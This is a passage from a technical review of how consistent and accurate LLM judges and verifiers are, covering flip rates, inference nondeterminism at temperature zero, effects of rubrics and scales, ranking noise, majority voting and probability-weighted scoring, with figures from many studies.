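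Researchers define "flip rate" differently, so published figures should be compared with care. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) defines it as the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which would be 42% for the verifier in the example. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, which would be 30%. With more than two possible verdicts, the chance that two runs disagree is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of each verdict.

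Little direct evidence shows how much of the variance comes from invented findings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) documents both unstable scores and false feedback in one judge, which scored a system's attempts to transcribe tables. When the judge scored the same attempt three times, the scores were usually identical, but the largest gap was 25 points. The example would produce this pattern of general agreement with occasional large jumps. In a separate audit, 28 of 48 pieces of the judge's feedback contradicted the correct table. Nobody checked whether the false feedback coincided with the jumps, so the link is plausible but unproven.

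### Rubrics, scales and borderline answers

A verifier can interpret a vague rubric differently on each run. If full marks require a step to be "adequately justified", the verifier may accept a short remark on one run and require a derivation on another. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) identifies two common errors of this kind. Verifiers accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement, or they added requirements that were not in the rubric, such as specific wording. These errors differed between models. One model could probably also switch between the lenient and strict readings on different runs, but the experiment did not test this.

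Narrow criteria can produce very steady verdicts. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses rubric items that each cover one point and need no outside context. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 510 of these items five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of them. The test didn't include a vague rubric for comparison, so the verdicts may have been steady partly because the items were easy.

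Comparing criteria with the same judge and texts gives better evidence that the criterion matters. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that scores from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 agreed well across runs for the coherence of summaries, but very poorly for fluency. The fluency result may have another explanation, though, because a reliability coefficient also falls when most of the texts deserve nearly the same score.

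A fine-grained scale reveals small differences between runs. Suppose a verifier's estimate of an answer's quality drifts between 6.8 and 7.2 out of 10. If it scores in whole numbers from 1 to 10, it gives a 7 every time. If it scores out of 100, it gives anything from 68 to 72 and rarely repeats a score, even though its estimate is just as stable. A coarse scale hides this drift unless the estimate is near a boundary, where the drift can turn a pass into a fail. Scores therefore tend to change more often on a finer scale, but by smaller amounts.

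Finer scales can still be useful if the software keeps the whole distribution. In tests by Kwok and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored successful attempts at computer tasks higher than failed ones 73.1% of the time with one score token and 77.5% with twenty. The ratio of the average score gap to its standard deviation rose only slightly, from 0.775 to 0.799. The scale also affects validity. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that LLM judges agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale, even where their reliability remained high.

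Verdicts on borderline answers often change between runs, even if the scores vary no more than usual. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the pass mark is 7. An answer with a mean score of 9 fails about 2% of the time, so two runs disagree about 4% of the time. An answer with a mean of 7 fails half the time, so two runs disagree half the time. Yorke found a similar contrast by measuring the judge's preference between two answers in one run and counting changes between other runs. When the judge had shown no preference, 43.4% of outcomes changed, compared with about 5% when the preference was strong. Yorke could not tell whether the two answers were equally good or the judge was simply unsure.

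### Why temperature zero is not enough

In principle, a model at temperature zero should produce the same text every time it gets the same prompt, but most hosted models do not. Horace He and colleagues explain the main reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers to calculate each token's score, and adding them in a different order can change the score's last digits.

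Horace He and colleagues repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, and every result was identical to the last bit. They show that many engineers were mostly wrong to blame the changing order of arithmetic on the thousands of calculations that a graphics chip runs in parallel, which may finish in a different sequence each time.

The batch size changes between runs. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. The programs that carry out the calculations (called kernels) divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change how the results are rounded. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. Usually this doesn't affect the output, because the most probable token is well ahead. But if two tokens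 are almost level, the rounding can reverse their order, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token.

Horace He and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts split further after that. This first difference is harmless in a biography, but in a verifier's analysis the two almost equally likely words might be "correctly" and "omits", which could change the score.

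Their remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a standard kernel may divide 1,000 items into four blocks of 250 at one time and a different number of blocks at another. The new kernel always uses blocks of 256, with a shorter one at the end. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. The kernels were slower, however. A test workload with a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds after they improved one of the kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes bringing the approach to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

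People who run their own models can use the fix, but someone using a hosted model generally cannot choose its kernels. Setting a random seed doesn't solve the problem either, because a seed controls only the sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) lists LLM judging among the practices that still rely on the false assumption that output is repeatable at temperature zero.

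Temperature matters a good deal. Sunkavalli compared runs at temperatures of 0.7 and 0, and attributed 38% to 100% of the variance between reruns to sampling, depending on the judge. Ayyagari found that four hosted judges still changed some verdicts at a temperature of 0. Batching is the likely cause, but Ayyagari did not isolate its effect.

Even repeatable output may not give the verifier's most likely score. Suppose the next word in an analysis is "omits" with probability 0.4, "correctly" with probability 0.35 and "properly" with probability 0.25. If "omits" leads to a 4 and the other two lead to a 9, sampling from these probabilities gives a 9 on 60% of runs. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely word, "omits", so the score is 4 on every run.

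### Changes that are not run-to-run noise

A verdict may also change because someone changed the prompt, the model or the order of the answers, and comparing two scores is not enough to identify the cause.

A judge that always picks the first answer is stable if the order is fixed, but it will pick a different winner about half the time if the answers are shuffled before each run. Yagubyan shuffled the order across 50 trials, so the resulting flip rates include both noise and any preference for a position. Ayyagari kept the order fixed for ten runs, then swapped it for ten more. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts differed on 2.86% of pairs of runs in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the overall winner was the same in both. Its instability therefore did not come from the order, at least for this pair of models, one of which was clearly stronger. Order may matter more when the answers are closely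 matched.

To measure the effect of a new prompt, researchers need to know how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same. Yorke rewrote the judging criteria to put accuracy first, and 26.9% of outcomes changed. But rerunning the old prompt changed 21.2% of outcomes, and rerunning the new one changed 19.3%. Subtracting the average of those two rates leaves only 6.7 percentage points as the effect of the new criteria. *JudgeSense* (2026) also compares each of 25 judges with its own reruns, and finds that rewording a request reduced agreement on all four tasks.

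Changes to the prompt can also shift verdicts in one direction, unlike random noise, which averages out. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that detailed prompts could reduce judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points on a task of marking answers right or wrong, although accuracy rarely changed much.

A new model version can also shift scores. In Sunkavalli's essay test, rerunning a judge typically moved an essay's score by about 43 points in either direction (one standard deviation). The upgrade from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, so a school that changed versions between two terms would see a sharp decline even if its students wrote equally well. The upgrade from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised scores by 125 points. Some providers also let a model's name point to a newer version without notice,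 so users may not know that the model has changed. Sunkavalli suggests keeping a fixed set of essays and rescoring them from time to time. With 20 essays, this check would usually have detected four of the five version changes in the study.

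## How much do scores vary, and what does that do to results built on them?

A rerun may change anywhere from one verdict in a thousand to half of all scores, depending on the judge, the task and the settings. An average over hundreds of answers hardly moves, because most changes cancel out. These changes matter more when a decision depends on a small gap or a single score, such as ordering neighbours in a ranking, applying a pass mark, or choosing between several similar outputs.

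### Measuring agreement between runs

Exact agreement is the share of items that get the same verdict on every run. It is easy to understand, but it falls as the number of runs grows. If a verifier gives its usual yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time on every item, three runs all agree on 73% of the items, and ten runs on only 35%. A flip rate largely avoids this problem because it counts how often two runs disagree, or how often a run differs from the most common verdict. For numerical scores, the standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean, which distinguishes a judge whose scores vary between 7 and 8 from one whose scores vary between 3 and 9.

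None of these measures corrects for agreement by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier give an example in which 95% of the items have one label and 5% have the other. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so even an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. With the 95/5 split, 90% agreement gives an alpha of 1 − 0.10/0.095, or about −0.05. If the two labels were equally common, the same 90% would give 0.8. Researchers often treat 0.8 as good agreement and about 0.67 as the lowest acceptable level. On a rating scale, alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that 4 against 5 counts less than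 1 against 5.

The dependability coefficient, φ(*k*), comes from educational testing. It estimates how reproducible a score is when one judge scores each item *k* times and averages the results:

φ(*k*) = *V*(items) / (*V*(items) + *V*(runs)/*k*)

*V*(items) is the variance between the items' long-run average scores, and *V*(runs) is the variance between runs on the same item. If *V*(items) is three times *V*(runs), φ is 0.75 for a single score and 0.86 for the average of two. The formula doesn't use the correct scores, so a judge that always marks essays 200 points too low can still have a φ of 1.

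### How often single verdicts change

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each with fixed prompts and settings. On SummaC, a collection of six datasets, a judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, it picks the better of two chatbot conversations or calls a tie. They used the 761 MT-Bench comparisons that at least two people had also judged. The accuracy figures below are for SummaC. Each is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common label.

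| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run (mean ± standard deviation) | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Qwen3, the steadiest of the three judges, gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Many of these comparisons probably have no clear winner, since alpha between the human raters was only 0.48. Using up to ten runs did not significantly change the judges' alpha.

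A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Turning off sampling, which makes a judge repeat its verdict, lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, but for each judge the drop was no larger than one standard deviation across single runs. This suggests only that the repeatable verdicts were no more accurate than the variable ones. Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that removing the randomness hurts performance therefore seems too strong.

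Yagubyan used far more runs on far fewer items. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair, averaged 13.6%. Few pairs were close to this average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight pairs above 20%. The highest rate was 56%. Rates can exceed 50% because a tie counts as a third verdict.

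These pairs were deliberately hard to judge, since the two answers had nearly the same average score, 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Some of the flips also came from shuffling the order of the answers. At a temperature of 0, with ten comparisons per pair, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one pair still had a flip rate of 50%.

The same judges also scored each answer separately, 50 times. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. The two answers' average scores differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, too little to detect in a single run. Noise between runs made up 44.7% of the total variance in scores. That share is high partly because nearly all the answers were good, which left little real difference to measure.

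Scores changed even more often in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. Twelve open-weight judges, three of them specially trained for judging, rated the answers to 5,000 prompts, scoring each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The steadiest judges, such as Qwen2.5 70B, gave their most common score on 70% to 80% of runs, and the least steady, such as Llama 8B, on 40% to 50%. By Yagubyan's definition, those are flip rates of 20% to 60%, though a score from 1 to 10 can change in more ways than a choice between two answers.

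Despite this variation, the judges often failed to tell answers apart. On the 10-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the better answer (by GPT-4's preference) a higher score in 61.2% of pairs and an equal or higher score in 88.3%, so about 27% of pairs were ties. On a 5-point scale, about 43% were ties.

Scores also vary more on some criteria than on others. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score answers to real questions from a company's chatbot, ten times each at temperatures of 0 and 1. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, and the completeness scores were the least stable. One answer explained why the chatbot could not supply a diagram that the user had asked for. The Gemini judge gave it 1 for completeness, treating the explanation as a full answer, while a GPT judge gave it 0.5 because it suggested no alternatives. A judge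 without a fixed definition of "complete" might also switch between those readings from run to run, though Lau did not test this.

In Lau's test, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made scores steadier for some models but not all. At a temperature of 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the accuracy of a few answers as 1 on some runs and 0 on others. This variation almost disappeared at the lower temperature. The GPT-4o models also became steadier, but the Claude models changed little, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied slightly more at the lower temperature. The company's data are private, so nobody else can repeat the test.

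Some apparent instability comes from replies that the scoring software can't read correctly, not from the model's judgment. Lau found that replies in the wrong format could lead the software to record a wrong or invalid score. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no readable verdict, apparently because the model had repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Forcing the reply into a fixed structure almost eliminated the problem. It makes sense to check for such failures before measuring flip rates.

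### Newer judges

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 17 judges, including several models from early 2026, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. The last column shows how often a judge's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench | Alpha between runs, JudgeBench | Verdicts changed by swapping the order, JudgeBench |
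|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.868 | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.992 | 0.979 | 36.7% |

These alphas are far higher than the 0.27 to 0.56 that Haldar and Hockenmaier found on MT-Bench. Differences in prompts, settings and the selection of comparisons probably explain much of the gap. Better models seem a weaker explanation, since GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, reached 0.959 here. Alphas from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the benchmark has the same name.

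Newer models seem less affected by the order of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed only about 2% of their JudgeBench verdicts when the answers were swapped. Qwen3 8B had the highest alpha in the table on both benchmarks but changed more than a third of its verdicts, so its consistency from run to run came partly from favoring one position.

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed baseline answer on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts. Two runs disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5's rate was 9.71%.

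As with Yagubyan's pairs, very few individual comparisons are close to the average. Gemini gave the same verdict on every run for 87.5% of comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The four judges differed mainly in how many comparisons received inconsistent verdicts, and much less in how often runs disagreed on those comparisons.

At a temperature of 0, Haiku 4.5 almost never changed its choice of winner in Ayyagari's test, but its scores varied noticeably in Lau's. The two tests measured different things, but the contrast still suggests that a judge's flip rate depends on the task. A team therefore can't assume that a published rate such as 0.13% will hold for its own rubric.

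### What noise does to rankings

A benchmark score combines many verdicts, so changes in single verdicts largely cancel out. In a test for *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 10% and 14% of each model's answers got different scores across the five runs, but no model's overall score moved by more than 0.0017. The closest two models were about 0.027 apart, so these changes were too small to affect the ranking of the three models.

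Yagubyan draws a more worrying conclusion from the 13.6% flip rate. On a benchmark of 100 questions, it implies about 13.6 "incorrect" outcomes per run, which Yagubyan considers enough to reverse rankings when neighbouring models are up to 10 points apart. This overstates the danger. "Incorrect" here means different from the judge's own usual verdict, and the changes go in both directions. If each verdict is a win or a loss and the verdicts vary independently, the standard deviation of a model's total number of wins is at most

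√(100 × 0.136 × 0.864) ≈ 3.4

So a rerun would typically move the total by about three wins. That can easily reverse the ranking of two models two wins apart, but it would rarely overturn a lead of ten.

Ayyagari's reruns are consistent with this. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top one, top three and top five each contained the same models in all ten runs, but two Llama models in the middle of the ranking swapped places in four of them. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, more than half of all pairs of runs had different models in the top three. Even a very steady judge can change a ranking if two models are close enough. With Haiku as the judge, the top five changed in at least 36% of pairs of runs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

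The choice of prompts made the rankings less certain than judge noise did. Ayyagari repeatedly drew random samples from the prompts and runs, and called two neighbouring models indistinguishable if their order held in fewer than 95% of the samples. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, resampling the runs alone left three of the nine neighbouring pairs indistinguishable. Resampling the prompts alone left six, as did resampling both, so even a perfectly repeatable judge would have left six pairs indistinguishable. To separate close models, a benchmark needs more prompts as well as more runs.

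Replacing the judge also had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs on Arena-Hard. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held on every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held on every run with every judge that tested them. Gemini was the only judge to place Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, which could be bias towards its own answers. However, a length limit cut off some answers, and judges may have treated these differently.

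The same two problems appear in *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that people may use to choose a product. It ranks 39 models for use in German public administration, partly with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Dalerci and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, fixed the random seed and scored 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. Overall scores for question answering ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, so neighbouring models were on average less than 0.006 apart. The comparison is rough, because the full benchmark uses more answers and some metrics that need no judge, both of which reduce the noise. Still, they consider the noise about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models, and advise readers to treat the ranks as broad tiers.

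Dalerci and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 score the same answers. The standard deviation between the three judges was two to four times that between runs of GPT-4o-mini. Much of the difference was consistent. Among the answers on which the judges disagreed most, GPT-4o-mini gave the lowest score for faithfulness to the source 90% of the time, because it rejected claims that the source supported only indirectly. Dalerci and colleagues argue that a strict judge may suit public administration. That is reasonable, but readers of the ranking need to know that someone chose a strict judge.

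### Pass marks and new versions

A judge that marks every model equally harshly doesn't change their ranking, but the same harshness can fail a student who has to reach a fixed pass mark. This makes Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring especially useful. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data, and reported the predictions that failed. The main test used the 977 Brazilian practice essays, and a second used 1,400 English ones.

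Variation between reruns was a minor problem. At a temperature of 0.7, nine of the twelve judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single score, and the other three needed two scores. Reruns accounted for 7.8% of the total variance in the Brazilian scores. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 16.7%, and their disagreements about particular essays accounted for another 14.3%.

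On the same Brazilian essays, the strictest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave an average score 219 points out of 1,000 lower than the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's average was 30 points above the human graders'. On the English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

Correlation with human scores cannot reveal this, because it stays the same if a judge subtracts 200 points from every essay. On the Brazilian essays, all twelve judges' scores had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, so a school that chose a judge by this figure would see almost no difference between them. The human scores come from practice-essay websites that do not document who graded what, so it is uncertain which judge is closest to the proper standard, but this does not affect the 219-point spread.

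Sunkavalli calculated the effect of this at a pass mark of 600. Essays that human graders had passed but Amazon's Nova Lite failed made up 56% of the total. Correcting the model's average score with 100 human-scored essays cut these wrongful failures to 10%, but the model then wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Repeating the scoring would not have helped much, because most of the error was the same on each run.

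New versions caused large shifts as well. Besides the 133-point drop from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and the 125-point rise from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, the audit covered three smaller changes:

| Version change | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would be "silent", with a judge's strictness changing while its agreement with human scores stayed the same, but agreement also moved in four of the five cases. A team that tracks agreement with people therefore has some chance of noticing a new version. Tracking the average score works better, since it also shows the direction and size of the shift. For the version change with the largest drop, rescoring 100 human-scored essays under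 each version and correcting for the difference removed almost all of the false decline.

Researchers cannot always keep using the old version. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 during the study, after the model had scored the Brazilian essays but before it could score the English ones.

Sunkavalli also predicted that if some judges are much stricter than others, correcting for this might change which judge agrees best with people. The corrections reversed some neighbouring ranks, but not by more than chance would produce. The test could detect only fairly large reversals, so smaller ones remain possible.

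### Choosing the best of several outputs

Selecting the best candidate is harder than ranking models, because the candidates all answer the same question and may differ only slightly. Each choice also uses only a few scores, so noise is unlikely to average out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* tests this kind of selection on a task where a program can measure each candidate's true quality.

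The experiment went as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted an image of a table into HTML, the code behind web pages.
2. The same model, acting as the judge, gave the result a score from 0 to 100 and listed errors. It saw the image but not the correct HTML.
3. The model used this feedback to revise the table. After seven revisions there were eight versions.
4. A selection rule picked the version with the highest score from the judge.
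5. A separate program compared every version with the correct HTML and calculated a similarity from 0 to 1.

Even at a temperature of 0, the judge gave a version the same score all three times in only 68.6% of cases. Its rankings of the versions were even less stable, with a Kendall's W of 0.36, where 1 means repeated rankings are identical and values near 0 mean they have nothing in common. On a set of 476 financial tables, the judge also gave both versions the same score in 49.1% of the pairs that actually differed.

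The experiment measured success by "recovery", the improvement over the first version as a share of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved. On the financial tables, recovery was −33% when the rule broke ties in favour of the earlier version, meaning the judge's picks were worse on average than the first version. On 272 tables from more varied documents, the same rule achieved a recovery of 28%.

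When the judge rescored a set of tables three times, with nothing else changed, recovery was −42.2% with the original scores and −30.5%, −5.5% and −7.1% with the new ones. A researcher who ran the test once might report that selection does serious harm, or that it makes little difference. Recovery was negative each time, so the study draws conclusions only about the direction of the effect.

Direct comparisons did not solve the problem. In a knockout tournament between the eight versions, repeated with four random seeds on 40 tables, the same version won only 20.5% of the time. Changes to the draw may explain part of this, but the study also attributes it to the judge's inconsistency.

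Perfectly steady scores would probably not have fixed the selection either, because the judge's rankings had little or even negative correlation with the measured quality. For example, the dataset's correct answer placed a section label in an ordinary cell in the first column. The judge marked this as an error that hid the table's hierarchy, and the model then turned the label into a header across the full width of the table, which lowered the similarity score. A reader might well prefer the judge's version, but repeating the scoring would not correct this mistake in a system that needs to match the dataset's conventions.

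These results come from one task, with judges that had no reference answer. In a smaller trial with other generator models, one model that started with poor tables clearly improved, and the judge's picks then beat random choice. Selecting by score seems most likely to work when the candidates differ a lot, which is also when noise in the scores matters least.

### Steady scores and agreement with people

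Tiwari's experiment with two small local judges shows most clearly that stable scores can be inaccurate. Both judges nearly always repeated their scores, but those scores correlated only weakly with the human graders' scores. Their rubric described five score ranges, so missing instructions alone don't explain the weak correlation. Tiwari also averaged each judge's three scores before comparing them with the human scores, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain it either.

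Llama-3-8B repeated its scores more often than Qwen2.5-7B but was less accurate. It missed the human average by 27.7 points out of 100, compared with 18.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the 95% confidence intervals for these two errors do not overlap. Choosing between them by repeatability would have meant picking the less accurate judge, though two models are too few to suggest that steadier judges are generally worse.

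Most of Llama-3-8B's error came from scoring answers too high, by an average of 23 points. Subtracting 23 points from every score would remove much of the error, but it wouldn't change the order of the answers, and so the correlation with the human scores would remain weak.

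## What does asking several times fix, and what does it leave wrong?

Repeated sampling averages out errors that vary from run to run, but not those a verifier makes every time. A majority vote can even make a frequent error nearly certain. Asking other models helps with some repeated errors, but less than the same number of independent votes would, because models often make the same mistakes. Human labels on a sample of answers can correct the average score, but not individual verdicts.

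### What averaging removes

Suppose an answer deserves the score *t*, and a verifier's scores for it have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The verifier's bias is μ − *t*. If *m* is the average of *k* runs, its error has two parts:

*m* − *t* = (*m* − μ) + (μ − *t*)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The first part averages zero and the second is a constant, so the product also averages zero. The average of (*m* − μ)² is the variance of *m*, which is σ²/*k* because separate runs on the same input are independent draws. This leaves

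expected squared error = bias² + σ²/*k*

With a bias of 1.5 points and a standard deviation of 1 point, the error falls as follows:

| Runs averaged | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 2.45 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 0.05 | 2.30 |
| No limit | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

Five runs remove four fifths of the variance but only about a quarter of the total error, which never falls below 2.25 however many runs are added.

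Random hallucinations can also cause bias. If the verifier invents a flaw on 30% of runs and gives a 4 instead of a 9, the average of many runs approaches 7.5. The median approaches the correct score of 9, because most runs don't invent the flaw. But if the verifier invents the flaw on more than half of its runs, the median approaches 4 and is further from the correct score than the mean.

### When a majority vote helps

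If a verifier is right with probability *p* on a particular item, the chance that at least three of five runs are right is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct runs, and the 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which runs are correct.

| One run right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right |
|---|---|---|
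| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 20% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

Voting raises accuracy on items that the verifier usually gets right and lowers it on the others, so the two effects can nearly cancel. If half the items are in the 70% row and half in the 40% row, five votes raise overall accuracy only from 55% to 58%, and accuracy on the 40% items falls.

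Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this pattern when two small models from 2024 answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. These shares sound worse than they are because they count even tiny losses, such as a drop from 2% to zero on a question the model almost always got wrong. Some losses were large, though, up to 47 percentage points on one question.

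The original self-consistency method relied on wrong answers differing from one another, so a correct answer could win with well under half the votes. A verifier that can only accept or reject lacks this protection, because all its wrong votes on a given question are the same.

Few judges have verdicts as evenly mixed as 70% to 30% on most items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured the correlation between one judge's repeated votes on the same items. A correlation of 1 means the judge is either always right or always wrong on each item, and 0 means it has the same chance of being right on every item. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Haldar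 and Hockenmaier also got only small gains from three votes, of 1.2 to 2.5 points.

The high correlation is consistent with the assumption that runs are independent. Runs on one item are separate draws, but most items have a *p* close to 0 or 1, so extra draws change little.

### Scores weighted by probability

The expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, needs only one run. Liu and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, G-Eval, in 2023. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the judge first writes out the steps for assessing a quality such as coherence. The software then calculates the expected score on a scale from 1 to 5, dividing by the total probability of those five scores so that other tokens the model might have written don't affect the result.

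Wang and colleagues found this weighted mean more accurate than the single most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3% when the judges scored each answer separately and gave no explanation.

Most of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. On those pairs the weighted mean picked the better answer 72% of the time, which accounts for about 3.7 of the 4 points gained (0.17 × 0.22). A weighted score is therefore more fine-grained but has the same bias, so a judge that overrates long answers will still overrate them.

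The method also adds little when nearly all the probability is on one score. In an example from *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), which uses a four-level scale, ChatGPT gave a score of 3 a probability of 99.68%, 2 a probability of 0.32%, and 4 a probability of about 0.005%. The weighted score is therefore 2.997.

When a judge writes an analysis before scoring, the full expected score has to average over the possible analyses as well as the possible scores. *G-VEval* (2024) includes both in its formula for judging image captions. One analysis is enough only if different analyses lead to nearly the same score. Otherwise the judge has to run several times. Repeated runs can also be used when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. For example, *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) ran its judge 20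 times at a temperature of 1 to estimate each score's weight in the average.

### Does agreement mean the answer is right?

People often treat agreement between runs as a measure of confidence. The largest test of this idea is *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The samples came in sets of 50, each from one model on one question. The models were answering questions, not verifying answers, but a vote across a verifier's runs raises the same issue.

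The table gives the GPQA results. "High agreement" means that at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer.

| Model | Entries with high agreement | Majority wrong, high-agreement entries | Majority wrong, all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |
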